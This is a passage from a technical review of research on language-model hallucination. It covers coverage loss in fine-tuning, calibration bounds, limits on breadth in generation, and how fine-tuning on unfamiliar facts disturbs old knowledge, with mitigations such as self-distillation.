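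*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on four datasets, giving 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. They focused on problems that the original model solved sometimes, but not almost always, in 16 attempts. In 11 combinations, decreases in the estimated chance of solving these problems after standard fine-tuning outweighed increases. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make previously reachable answers hard to sample, although it also shows that fine-tuning often makes them easier to sample.

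Studies of output diversity provide similar evidence. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to play games lost diversity in the first few passes over the data, much faster than they gained accuracy, and lost more than the accuracy gain required. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that diversity disappears at different stages in different training pipelines, and that the trained models express the same content in varied words. Diversity is only indirect evidence about coverage, since a model can also produce many different wrong answers.

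Reinforcement learning can also reduce coverage, as log loss can. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage as the expected number of samples needed to get a best possible answer, averaged over prompts. They construct a problem where this number is at most 6 before training, yet a basic reinforcement learning method makes the best answer exponentially unlikely while the average reward keeps rising. The method then needs exponentially many steps to recover. Their example has a single prompt and uses exact gradients, so coverage can collapse even without sampling noise or conflict between prompts.

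### Ways to preserve coverage

Part of the problem may be the method used to search for the MLE. Chen and colleagues analyse linear models trained with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each demonstration. For some prompts, the adjustments grow with the length of the answer, so the step size has to be small, which slows learning from other prompts. As a result, coverage can worsen in proportion to answer length. Averaging the adjustments over a batch of demonstrations, then dividing the average by a quantity close to its size, removes this dependence on length. They speculate that Adam, a widely used training method that also rescales its adjustments, has a similar benefit.

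Developers can also choose a better checkpoint from an ordinary training run. They normally keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations, which can be a poor choice for coverage. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares every pair of checkpoints. Each checkpoint's count against a rival is the number of held-out demonstrations to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is the smallest. This method doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's true probabilities, and its guarantee holds even if no checkpoint matches the demonstrator. With N = 10, it would pick the policy with better coverage in the example with rare prompts. In the graph experiment, it selected checkpoints with higher pass@N than choosing by lowest KL divergence did.

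A small change to fine-tuning can also help. Malladi and colleagues skip the demonstrations in each batch whose loss has fallen most since fine-tuning began, so that the model does not grow ever more certain of answers it can already produce. This raised pass@16 over standard fine-tuning in 15 of the 18 combinations, by up to 16.8 percentage points, but had a mixed effect on pass@1. After reinforcement learning, pass@1 was higher than with standard fine-tuning in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points, including the three on code, where it had been lower before reinforcement learning.

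Another option is to keep log loss and change the demonstrations. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each programming problem, each time showing it its earlier attempts and asking for something different. Without checking whether the solutions were correct, they then fine-tuned the model to produce each one from the problem alone. Pass@100 rose from 85.1% to 96.0% on one benchmark, from 74.9% to 87.4% on another and from 50.7% to 63.2% on a third, while pass@1 fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. Training on five independently written solutions changed pass@100 by between −3.4 and +1.8 points. The gains persisted on problems left out of training. Log loss thus preserved variety when the training answers contained it, which suggests that some of the coverage lost in fine-tuning comes from having too few kinds of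 answer to each prompt.

Changing only how a program samples from the model takes less compute but is more limited. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of the next tokens more equal. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 98% and 2%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 87.5% and 12.5%. It also makes unsuitable tokens more likely, and a single one can ruin a long answer. On the first of the three benchmarks, Fithian and colleagues found that the original model's pass@100 peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6 and dropped steeply near 3. The fine-tuned model reached 96.0%, but the confidence intervals for the two results overlap, so it is uncertain whether fine-tuning is better than using the best temperature.

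Chen and colleagues analyse a decoding method that updates the model's weights as it generates an answer. After sampling each token, the method takes a small training step that makes that token more probable, then samples the next token with the updated weights. It restores the original weights when the answer is complete. If training also updated the weights after every token, decoding this way reproduces the conditions under which the model learned to predict the demonstrations. For linear models, the resulting coverage bound does not depend on the answer's length and is slightly better than the bound for maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues have not shown that the guarantee extends to transformers.

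## Do errors come from matching the demonstrations or from failing to match them?

According to the calibration account, a model errs because its probabilities agree with the data, while according to the capacity account, it errs because it fails to resemble the demonstrator. Both can be true because they concern different kinds of agreement. A calibrated model gives the right total probability to each group of statements it treats as equally probable, but the source may divide that total within the group quite differently. To resemble the demonstrator, a model must give each individual answer roughly the right probability.

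If the demonstrator is always right, matching it closely can't cause errors. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) points out that a model's error rate is then at most its total variation distance from the demonstrator. Calibration doesn't limit the error rate in this way, because a calibrated model can still be far from the demonstrator.

### Two models that lack the same facts

In the earlier example, a source mentions 100 people's birthdays equally often and the training data contain 70 of them. One model repeats the 70 and guesses the others, while another only repeats the 70:

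| | Repeats 70, guesses 30 | Only repeats 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from the source | 29.9% | 30% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 30 points |
| Log loss above the source's own | 1.77 | infinite |
| True birthdays underweighted by a factor of 1,000 or more | 0% | 30% |
| Error rate | 29.9% | 0% |

The two models are almost equally far from the source, because neither has the other 30 birthdays. The guessing model spreads the missing 30% of its probability over possible dates, nearly all of them wrong. The repeating model gives that 30% to birthdays it has seen. The guessing model has the lower log loss, since a single new birthday makes the repeating model's loss infinite. So the errors have two causes. The model lacks the information to match the source fully, and training it towards calibration makes it fill the gap with guesses.

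The capacity account describes the same situation as a policy class too large for the data to narrow down. If anyone may have any birthday, 365³⁰ policies fit the 70 known dates equally well. With the strict and lenient rules, a better learner could give an answer that both rules accept, but here no date for an unknown birthday is right under all the remaining policies.

Coverage is stricter than calibration because it applies to individual answers, but less strict than a full match because it allows errors up to a chosen factor. A model that gives all 36,500 combinations of person and date the same probability is calibrated, yet it underweights every true birthday by a factor of 365. The guesses in the table improve coverage. Someone who asks the guessing model about one of the 30 people, and can check dates, has a 95% chance of finding the correct birthday within about 1,100 samples, whereas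 the repeating model will never produce it.

Joshi and colleagues argue that matching the demonstrator is unnecessary for accuracy and sometimes impossible. They read the calibration results of Kalai and colleagues as going further by suggesting that matching and accuracy may be in tension, so that insisting on a match could reduce the reward. If the demonstrator is always correct, this can be true only of matching it in aggregate, since an exact copy would never err. Whether the two goals conflict also depends on how one scores "I don't know". Under the exam marking that Joshi and colleagues use, abstaining scores zero, so guessing a birthday raises expected accuracy slightly. The conflict that Kalai and colleagues prove is instead between calibration and a low error rate.

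### Deliberate miscalibration

If calibration leads to guessing, making a model miscalibrated might reduce its errors. Miao and Kearns (2026) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They gave each true fact a random number of copies and drew the training data from those copies. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, so a few facts had very many copies and most had few. They varied the singleton rate by changing the shape of the distribution, which changed how many facts appeared only once.

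The researchers trained their simplest models, bigram models that predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model can easily attach one film's director to another film's cast. The hallucination rate rose almost linearly with the share of singletons, from about 0% when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when all were. Under the bound, the hallucination rate can be lower than the singleton rate only if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate.

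Miao and Kearns added miscalibration without changing the singleton rate by counting every pair of neighbouring items twice in some of the training facts. Doing this for 312 of the 5,000 facts halved the hallucination rate in some cases, with the largest effects at high singleton rates. Doing it for all 5,000 had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

They then fine-tuned four small language models on synthetic biographies, using ordinary log loss. They measured how often each model hallucinated when writing freely and, separately, how often its most probable answer to a question about a particular fact was wrong. Hallucination rates were again lower when singleton rates were lower. In one run with T5-Small, 27.65% of the training examples were singletons. Two thirds of the way through training, the researchers began showing the model 5% of the examples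 ten times as often. Miscalibration rose, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

The model's errors on direct questions fell slightly after the change and then levelled off. Without the change, they kept falling slowly, but hallucination stayed higher. The extra repetition therefore did not damage what the model had learned, but it prevented some of the improvement that further ordinary training would have brought.

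The result did not hold for the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples late in training increased their hallucinations, while repeating examples at the start reduced them by 8 to 10%. Early repetition made no difference to the T5 models' final rate. Repeating examples both early and late helped none of the four models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the results differ because the two designs process text differently, but they do not test this.

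These results fit the bound, which implies only that a well-calibrated model must err. A miscalibrated model can err more or less often, depending on the direction of the miscalibration. Suppose the guessing model in the birthday example put 10% of its probability on guesses instead of 30%. It would be miscalibrated by 20 points and err about 10% of the time. If it put 50% on guesses, it would be miscalibrated by the same amount but err about half the time.

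### Calibration after further training

How far the calibration account applies to a finished model depends on how calibrated that model is. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, but GPT-4 is now an old model. The finding also does not show whether reinforcement learning moved probability towards known facts or towards guesses, and its effect on errors depends on which of these happened.

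A more recent paper, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, reports calibration error for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, after it was fine-tuned to propose chemical formulas. The error was nearly the same at every singleton rate after one pass over the data, but grew with the singleton rate after three or five passes. Developers often make several passes over their demonstrations, so fine-tuned models may be least calibrated on the rare facts for which the bound would otherwise predict the most errors.

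### Probability on unseen statements

Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements absent from the training data. If the training data are all true, every false statement is absent from them, so a model that never innovates never hallucinates. They prove that the converse, that a model that never hallucinates never innovates, almost holds.

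The proof keeps two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are sparse and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones. If each unseen statement is true with probability q, the expected number of true ones among them is a million times q, which can't exceed 1,000, so q is at most 0.1%. Any unseen statement the model might produce is therefore false with probability at least 99.9%.

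With K true statements at most and U unseen ones, they also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU)).

For the numbers above and δ = 0.05, the model assigns at least 98% of its probability on unseen statements to false ones. The size of the training set does not appear in the bound, so the bound does not weaken for large training sets, even without the 2024 result's assumption about expected frequencies.

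Calibration matters to this argument only because, if any mass is missing, a calibrated model must give some probability to unseen statements. This probability produces the errors, so a miscalibrated model that gives unseen statements 10% of its probability will also err about 10% of the time. Repeating training examples can therefore help only if it moves probability from unseen statements to seen ones.

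The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. This assumption fails for statements that follow a rule, such as sums. A model that answers a new sum produces a statement that was not in its training data, so under this assumption it would almost always be wrong. Das and Srivastava also allow some unseen statements to be more likely than others, up to r times as likely as the average one. The 98% in the example then falls to 80% for r = 10, and the guarantee disappears at r = 50. A model that has learned a useful rule can easily exceed r = 50.

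They tested the link between innovation and hallucination on a task where the assumption probably fails. They trained models on 2,350 short customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it. A person and four language models then judged whether the generated texts were reviews. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the share that did not appear in the training data. But models this simple produce mostly garbled text when they depart from their training data. A current chatbot could write thousands of new reviews that any of these judges would accept, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that generalise well.

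### New answers that follow a pattern

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* replaces the assumption with one better suited to science. Some unseen statements belong to a frontier of plausible candidates, each of which is true with a probability between α and β. The others are indistinguishable from noise. When a model proposes candidates from the frontier, the expected ratio of true to false proposals lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If the probabilities range from 20% to 50%, for example, the model makes on average between one and four false proposals for each true one.

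The researchers tested the effect of singletons by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model had to name a material from a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a partial description of a crystal. A singleton was a set of elements that appeared in only one training example. They built training sets of equal size with singleton rates from 0% to 100%, and tested the models on materials that entered a public database after the training snapshot.

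Both models found more of the new materials as the singleton rate rose, and the same happened in a second task, on DNA sequences. The pattern persisted when the researchers held the number of different element sets constant, so variety alone does not explain it. They measured hallucinations only for gpt-oss-20b on materials, using unseen examples from the same period as the training data. In that test, correct and incorrect new answers increased together.

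This is the direction the singleton bound predicts, in models much larger than those of Miao and Kearns, although the experiment does not check the bound's numerical value. It also shows that suppressing guesses can reduce discoveries. After three or five passes over the data, calibration error grew with the singleton rate, but discoveries no longer did. The extra passes helped at low singleton rates, but a single pass gave the most discoveries at high ones. The discovery counts are probably too low, because only the exact material in the database counted as correct, even if another material would have met the requirements.

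A model can give a wrong answer even when it can correctly state the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a question might ask which physicist did not formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. In a names-only version of the test, GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web access answered between 2.5% and 37.2% of 2,925 such questions incorrectly. In many of these cases, the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

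A second test used 500 everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues think that common associations, such as the one between short distances and walking, override what the prompt requires. If so, the models reproduce a frequent pattern in their training data but fail to match how a competent person would answer that prompt. The experiments show that the errors occur but not that frequency causes them. Their proof nearly assumes its conclusion, because one of its premises is that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidate answers.

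### Validity and breadth

In a separate line of theory, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied whether a learner can avoid errors without becoming repetitive. Their learner sees an endless series of valid texts and knows a list of candidate sets, one of which is the true set of valid texts. It must eventually produce only new valid texts. They proved that this is possible for any countable list (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), even when the learner can never work out which set is the true one.

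In a small example with numbers instead of texts, one candidate set contains every positive integer. For each number i, another contains every even number plus the odd numbers up to i. A learner that always gives a new even number is never wrong, but if every positive integer is valid, it leaves out all the odd ones. To include them, it must eventually produce odd numbers larger than any it has seen, and no finite number of valid examples can rule out a candidate set in which those are invalid.

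Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) generalize this in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They say that a learner has breadth if, given enough examples, its model can produce every valid text outside the training data. They prove that no learner whose model writes token by token can have breadth and avoid all errors, unless a learner could eventually identify the true set from valid examples alone. Earlier work had shown that such identification is impossible for most lists of interest.

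Log loss favours breadth. It gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigns zero probability to a valid text in the data, but penalises invalid texts only through the probability they take from valid ones. As with the two birthday models, the errors occur because training pushes the model to cover everything the demonstrator might say, even when it cannot distinguish valid answers from invalid ones.

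Examples marked as invalid would supply that information. In the number example, learning that 7 is invalid leaves only the sets whose odd numbers stop before 7. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both valid and invalid examples, a learner can achieve breadth without errors for any countable list. They see this as a reason to use human feedback after pretraining.

Their impossibility result counts every text a model could ever produce, however rarely. A real network gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so it counts as making errors even if users would never see one. The result also requires complete breadth or something close to it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei eventually makes no errors and covers at least half of the valid texts for any countable list. No algorithm can guarantee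 more than half, because the learner isn't allowed to repeat the examples it receives, and those could make up the other half.

Panigrahi and colleagues let the learner keep making errors at a limited rate and consider uncountable collections of candidate sets. For any error rate above zero, they find a collection that a learner can handle at that rate but at no lower one. But allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. In one of their collections, a learner can eventually stop making errors but covers only a vanishing share of the valid texts, and no error rate would let it cover more. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that when breadth must also be timely, a learner must make some errors to achieve it, though it can make them rare.

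### When no available model matches the demonstrator

Wu and colleagues prove that a learner can fail even when it has only two models to choose from, one of which is always right. In a version with finite numbers, there are two topics, each with a trillion plausible statements. Every statement about the first topic is true, but only 100 million about the second are, scattered at random. The demonstrator picks a topic by coin flip and then states a random truth about it. One model makes random statements about the first topic and is always right, while the other makes random statements about the second and is wrong 99.99% of the time.

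The learner doesn't know which topic is which. Among 1,000 demonstrations, about 500 come from each topic, and the chance that any statement from the sparse topic appears twice is only about 0.1%. The two topics look alike, so the learner can only guess which model to use. With more data, repeated statements would eventually reveal the sparse topic, but larger topics would make repeats rare again. The original proof shows that for any sample size, there is a case in which the learner has a more than one-third chance of picking a model that is always wrong.

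These errors come from failing to match the demonstrations. Even the accurate model is at a total variation distance of one half from the demonstrator, because it never mentions the other topic. A learner that could choose any policy would avoid errors by repeating the demonstrations. The theorem shows that truthful data do not guarantee a truthful model, but choosing between two models is much more restrictive than training a neural network, so the theorem does not show that such failures are common.

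Repeating the demonstrations is of little use to someone who wants new answers, so Wu and colleagues assume that the true set of facts belongs to a class of limited capacity, similar to the small reward class of Joshi and colleagues. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, which can be finite even when the class is infinite. Under this assumption, a learner that can choose any policy can avoid nearly all errors while its model carries as much information as the demonstrator. The assumption may not be enough if the learner must choose from a fixed set of models. They give an example, with only two candidate sets of facts and two models, in which every such learner must hallucinate.

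## Does fine-tuning on facts the model does not know cause hallucination?

Most of the theorems so far assume a model learns everything from a single set of examples. A fine-tuned model has also learned from pretraining, and the people who write its demonstrations don't know exactly what it learned there. Some of their correct answers will state facts the model has never seen, and several researchers have argued that such answers teach it to make things up.

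### The knowledge-mismatch argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know can cause hallucination. He compared a pretrained model to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure that reads answers from the graph. If a demonstration gives "sci-fi" as the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains this fact, the model learns to look answers up. If a demonstration gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph lacks this fact, answering "Solo" still lowers the log loss. Training therefore teaches the model to answer without having the fact.

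The mismatch can also make a model withhold what it knows. A demonstrator who knows less than the model will sometimes write "I don't know" where the model could have answered, and the model learns to copy that. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT states many facts that the small model lacks. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that the small model may learn to abstain on questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not.

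According to Goldberg, a model trained on a fact it doesn't know may harmlessly memorise that question and answer, or it may learn the harmful habit of producing a plausible answer to any similar question. The argument alone doesn't establish which happens. One reader of the essay objected that fine-tuning usually changes all the weights, so it can add "Solo" to the graph as pretraining would have done. Another pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, fine-tuned models hallucinated less than the pretrained ones. That comparison is inconclusive because fine-tuning could help a model use the facts it has while also encouraging it to guess about others.

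Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, had already put the argument in terms of probability. Suppose a person's answer x depends on information h that the model lacks. The model can match the person's answers only on average over h:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h).

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h at random and then answering as someone who had observed it would. A good imitator therefore guesses the missing information and writes as confidently as someone who had it. Gao calls this miscalibrated because the confidence doesn't match what the model knows. The same model can be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which compares its statements with the data source.

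Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse the problem formally in *Shaking the foundations*. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. Each box holds the prize half the time, so a model that sees only the expert's choices learns to open either box with probability one half. It finds the frog half the time, even though it matches the demonstrations perfectly. The earlier result that an exact copy of an always-correct demonstrator never errs doesn't apply, because it assumes that correctness depends only on the prompt and the answer. Here correctness also depends on where the prize is, which the prompt leaves out.

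After opening a box at random, the model also wrongly predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because the opened box contained the prize in every demonstration. The correct probability is one half. The model treats its own choice as evidence of what an informed expert knew. Similarly, a language model that has guessed a date of birth can then calculate an age from it, as if the date came from someone who had checked it.

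Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert who picks the best of five slot-machine arms 60% of the time. In two of the three runs they show, an imitator settled on a wrong arm when it treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them. When it learned only from the payouts, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs. They point out that more demonstrations or a larger network would not remove the bias, although it is small when the rest of the text reveals the information hidden from the imitator.

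Facts the model does not know are a milder case than the boxes, where the prize moves between demonstrations. A person's birthday stays the same, so a model can learn it from enough mentions. The result about the boxes applies in full only when the demonstrator uses information that is never in the prompt, such as a document on their desk.

### What the accounts predict

Under the guarantees for small policy classes, correct demonstrations help whether their facts are new or familiar to the model, and more demonstrations help more. But the guarantees cover only prompts from the same source as the demonstrations. If pretraining taught a fact and no demonstration mentions it, the fine-tuning loss has no term for it. A model with the lowest possible loss may then give any answer about that fact, as with the strict and lenient rules. The capacity account is therefore consistent with a model forgetting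 old facts, but it doesn't predict which ones or how many.

Adding many new facts that appear only once raises the singleton rate, so the calibration account predicts more errors about other obscure facts but not about well-documented ones. The coverage account predicts that correct answers will lose probability as training makes a model more confident in other answers. This loss depends more on how long training continues than on whether the facts are new.

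The knowledge-mismatch argument predicts that a model will guess more as the share of unknown facts in its fine-tuning data grows. The guesses should appear mainly on questions the model can't answer, though a strong enough habit of guessing might also make it give wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer.

### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the pretrained model factual questions, such as where a place is located or who founded a company, using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they took its most probable answer and 16 sampled ones, and sorted the facts into four groups:

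- highly known, if the most probable answer was always right (24% of facts);
- maybe known, if it was sometimes right (23%);
- weakly known, if only sampled answers were ever right (17%);
- unknown, if no answer was right (36%).

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. No test question appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

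The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference at that point, but would have helped a great deal after 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything.

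The next table gives accuracy at the peak and then after 50 passes, according to how well the pretrained model knew the answer:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% | 9.0% → 8.5% | 0.6% → 0.7% |
| Maybe known only | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% | 12.1% → 12.9% | 1.0% → 1.3% |
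| Unknown only | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 6.5% → 12.2% | 0.6% → 3.2% |
| Natural mixture | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% | 14.1% → 14.8% | 1.8% → 2.5% |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model gave wrong answers for 44% of the facts it had known best. With the natural mixture, the same amount of training lowered accuracy on those facts by only 2.5 percentage points. The severe damage therefore required both an extreme data set and far more training than was best.

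Across all the training runs, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned).

For seven kinds of question not included in fine-tuning, the corresponding effects were +3.2 and −3.0 points. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The formula describes a correlation in a single model, but the harm appeared as the model memorised unknown facts, which is evidence against Goldberg's expectation that memorising them would be harmless.

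Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that when a model can't answer a question, it falls back on a "blind guess", the single distribution over answers that gives the lowest total loss on all unfamiliar training examples. For log loss, this distribution matches the frequency of each answer among those examples.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, half of those answers were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second towards half B and half C. Both still favoured the right letter on familiar questions. The calibration account predicts this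 behaviour for a model that can't tell a group of questions apart.

Fine-tuning on a fact can do harm even if pretraining included that fact. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned models on either the better-known or the less-known half of a set of true facts. Accuracy with the better-known half was 7% higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 6% and 4% higher on two sets of factual questions. A gap also appeared in a simulation where pretraining had covered every fact and the model could recall all of them in their original format.

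Ghosal and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortcut. A model asked for someone's occupation can answer "actor", a common occupation, without using the person's name. They prove that, in a one-layer transformer, training on weakly stored facts shifts attention from the name to the type of question, while training on strongly stored facts counteracts the shift. The model loses access to weakly stored facts first, though they remain in the weights.

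Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, observed this shift in larger networks. They invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a year of birth, and taught a model some of the facts before fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute was new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did severe damage if they were the only examples of their kind. Mixing in known facts of the same kind made the decline much more gradual, so the overall share of new facts is a poor guide to the harm.

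The model's attention to people's names fell as the share of new facts in the training data rose. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored that attention and much of the accuracy.

### Interference between similar names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat these errors as a form of forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know, then tested it on other facts it knew well. Accuracy reached 93% in the first passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

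Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know might cause hallucination in three ways. The model might learn to answer even when it doesn't know the answer, as Schulman suggested. It might run out of capacity to store facts, which is different from capacity in the sense of the size of a policy class. Or learning a new fact might disturb old facts that the network represents in a similar way.

To separate these, they taught the model which country each invented place belongs to. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model always learned all of them. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million recombined names, but by no more than 4 with a million identifiers. Replacing the countries with invented names or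 identifiers made little difference, so the damage came from the place names.

In a finer comparison with 10,000 new facts, they replaced one or two pieces of each recombined name with random ones:

| New names | Similarity to real city names before fine-tuning | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined, two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
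| Recombined, one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against a simple limit on storage, because a million identifiers should fill the network as fast as a million names. It is weaker evidence against a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues argue that such a habit would do the same damage whatever the names looked like. But a model might guess mainly on questions that resemble the ones it learned to guess on, and a question about "Loc_fcfb46ee" doesn't much resemble one about Milan. Their test also leaves out questions the model could never answer, to which the knowledge-mismatch argument applies most directly.

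Measurements inside the network support the interference explanation. The model's internal representations of real places shifted by about 5% in the first training pass, whether it was learning recombined names or identifiers. The shift later grew to 11% with recombined names but stayed near 5% with identifiers.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. The network represents each subject by a vector k, called its key, and the score of an answer depends on how the stored facts respond to that key. A training step on a new subject j changes the score of an answer for an old subject h by

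learning rate × answer term × (kⱼ · kₕ).

The answer term is positive for the answer that the step teaches, and the last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to how similar the two names are to the network. After M new facts, the typical disturbance to an old one is proportional to

learning rate × √(M × average squared overlap / d),

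where d is the length of the vectors. The model forgets the old fact when the disturbance exceeds the lead of the right answer over its closest rival. This fits the finding that less secure facts suffer more. Accuracy on maybe-known facts fell by about 21 points, compared with 13 for highly known ones.

Taken literally, the formula conflicts with the measurements. Given the similarities in the table, a million identifiers should disturb old facts about six times as much as 10,000 recombined names, but the identifiers did less damage. The measured similarities may include a component that all names share and that causes no interference. The derivation also assumes that no two new facts have the same answer, which is false when a million places share a few hundred countries. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and the experiments support the general idea of interference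 better than they support this formula.

### Self-distillation

If learning new facts disturbs old ones, a developer can avoid the damage by keeping the model from learning the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this by updating only the attention blocks, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The model still learned the question format. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, updating the whole attention block no longer protected old facts, so they had to update only one component of it.

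To learn new facts and keep old ones, they used self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then trained on known and new facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

loss = −log π(y | x) + KL(copy ‖ current model).

The training program adds up the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities over the answer.

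Suppose the answer is a single token, and the copy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 5% and a rival answer 60%. Log loss alone is lowest when the demonstrated answer has probability 1 and all others have zero. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at the average of that target and the copy's predictions, which gives the demonstrated answer 52.5% and the rival 30%. The demonstrated answer is now the most probable, but the other answers keep half the probability the copy gave them. Kaplan and colleagues sharpen both distributions before comparing them, which changes these figures but not the principle.

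| Method | New facts learned | Old facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Updating attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, which restricts the form of weight changes | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the drop from the peak from about 15 points to about 2. Three other methods, which penalise large weights or changes in the weights, retained between 80% and 83%. A penalty on weight changes doesn't distinguish a change that raises the score of "Greece" for Milan from one that affects no stored fact, whereas self-distillation constrains the scores directly. Self-distillation worked about as well when the penalty covered only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but it didn't work at all when the penalty covered 76 random tokens.

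The two larger models retained 85% to 86% of old facts after ordinary fine-tuning and about 95% after self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Its accuracy on old facts ended 2.6 points below the pretrained model's with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.1 points above it with self-distillation. A judge model rated the two methods' answers about equally. The factual test had only 229 questions, so 2.6 points is about six questions. The problem seems much smaller with ordinary instruction data than in the experiments designed to produce it.

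### Errors on new facts and on old ones

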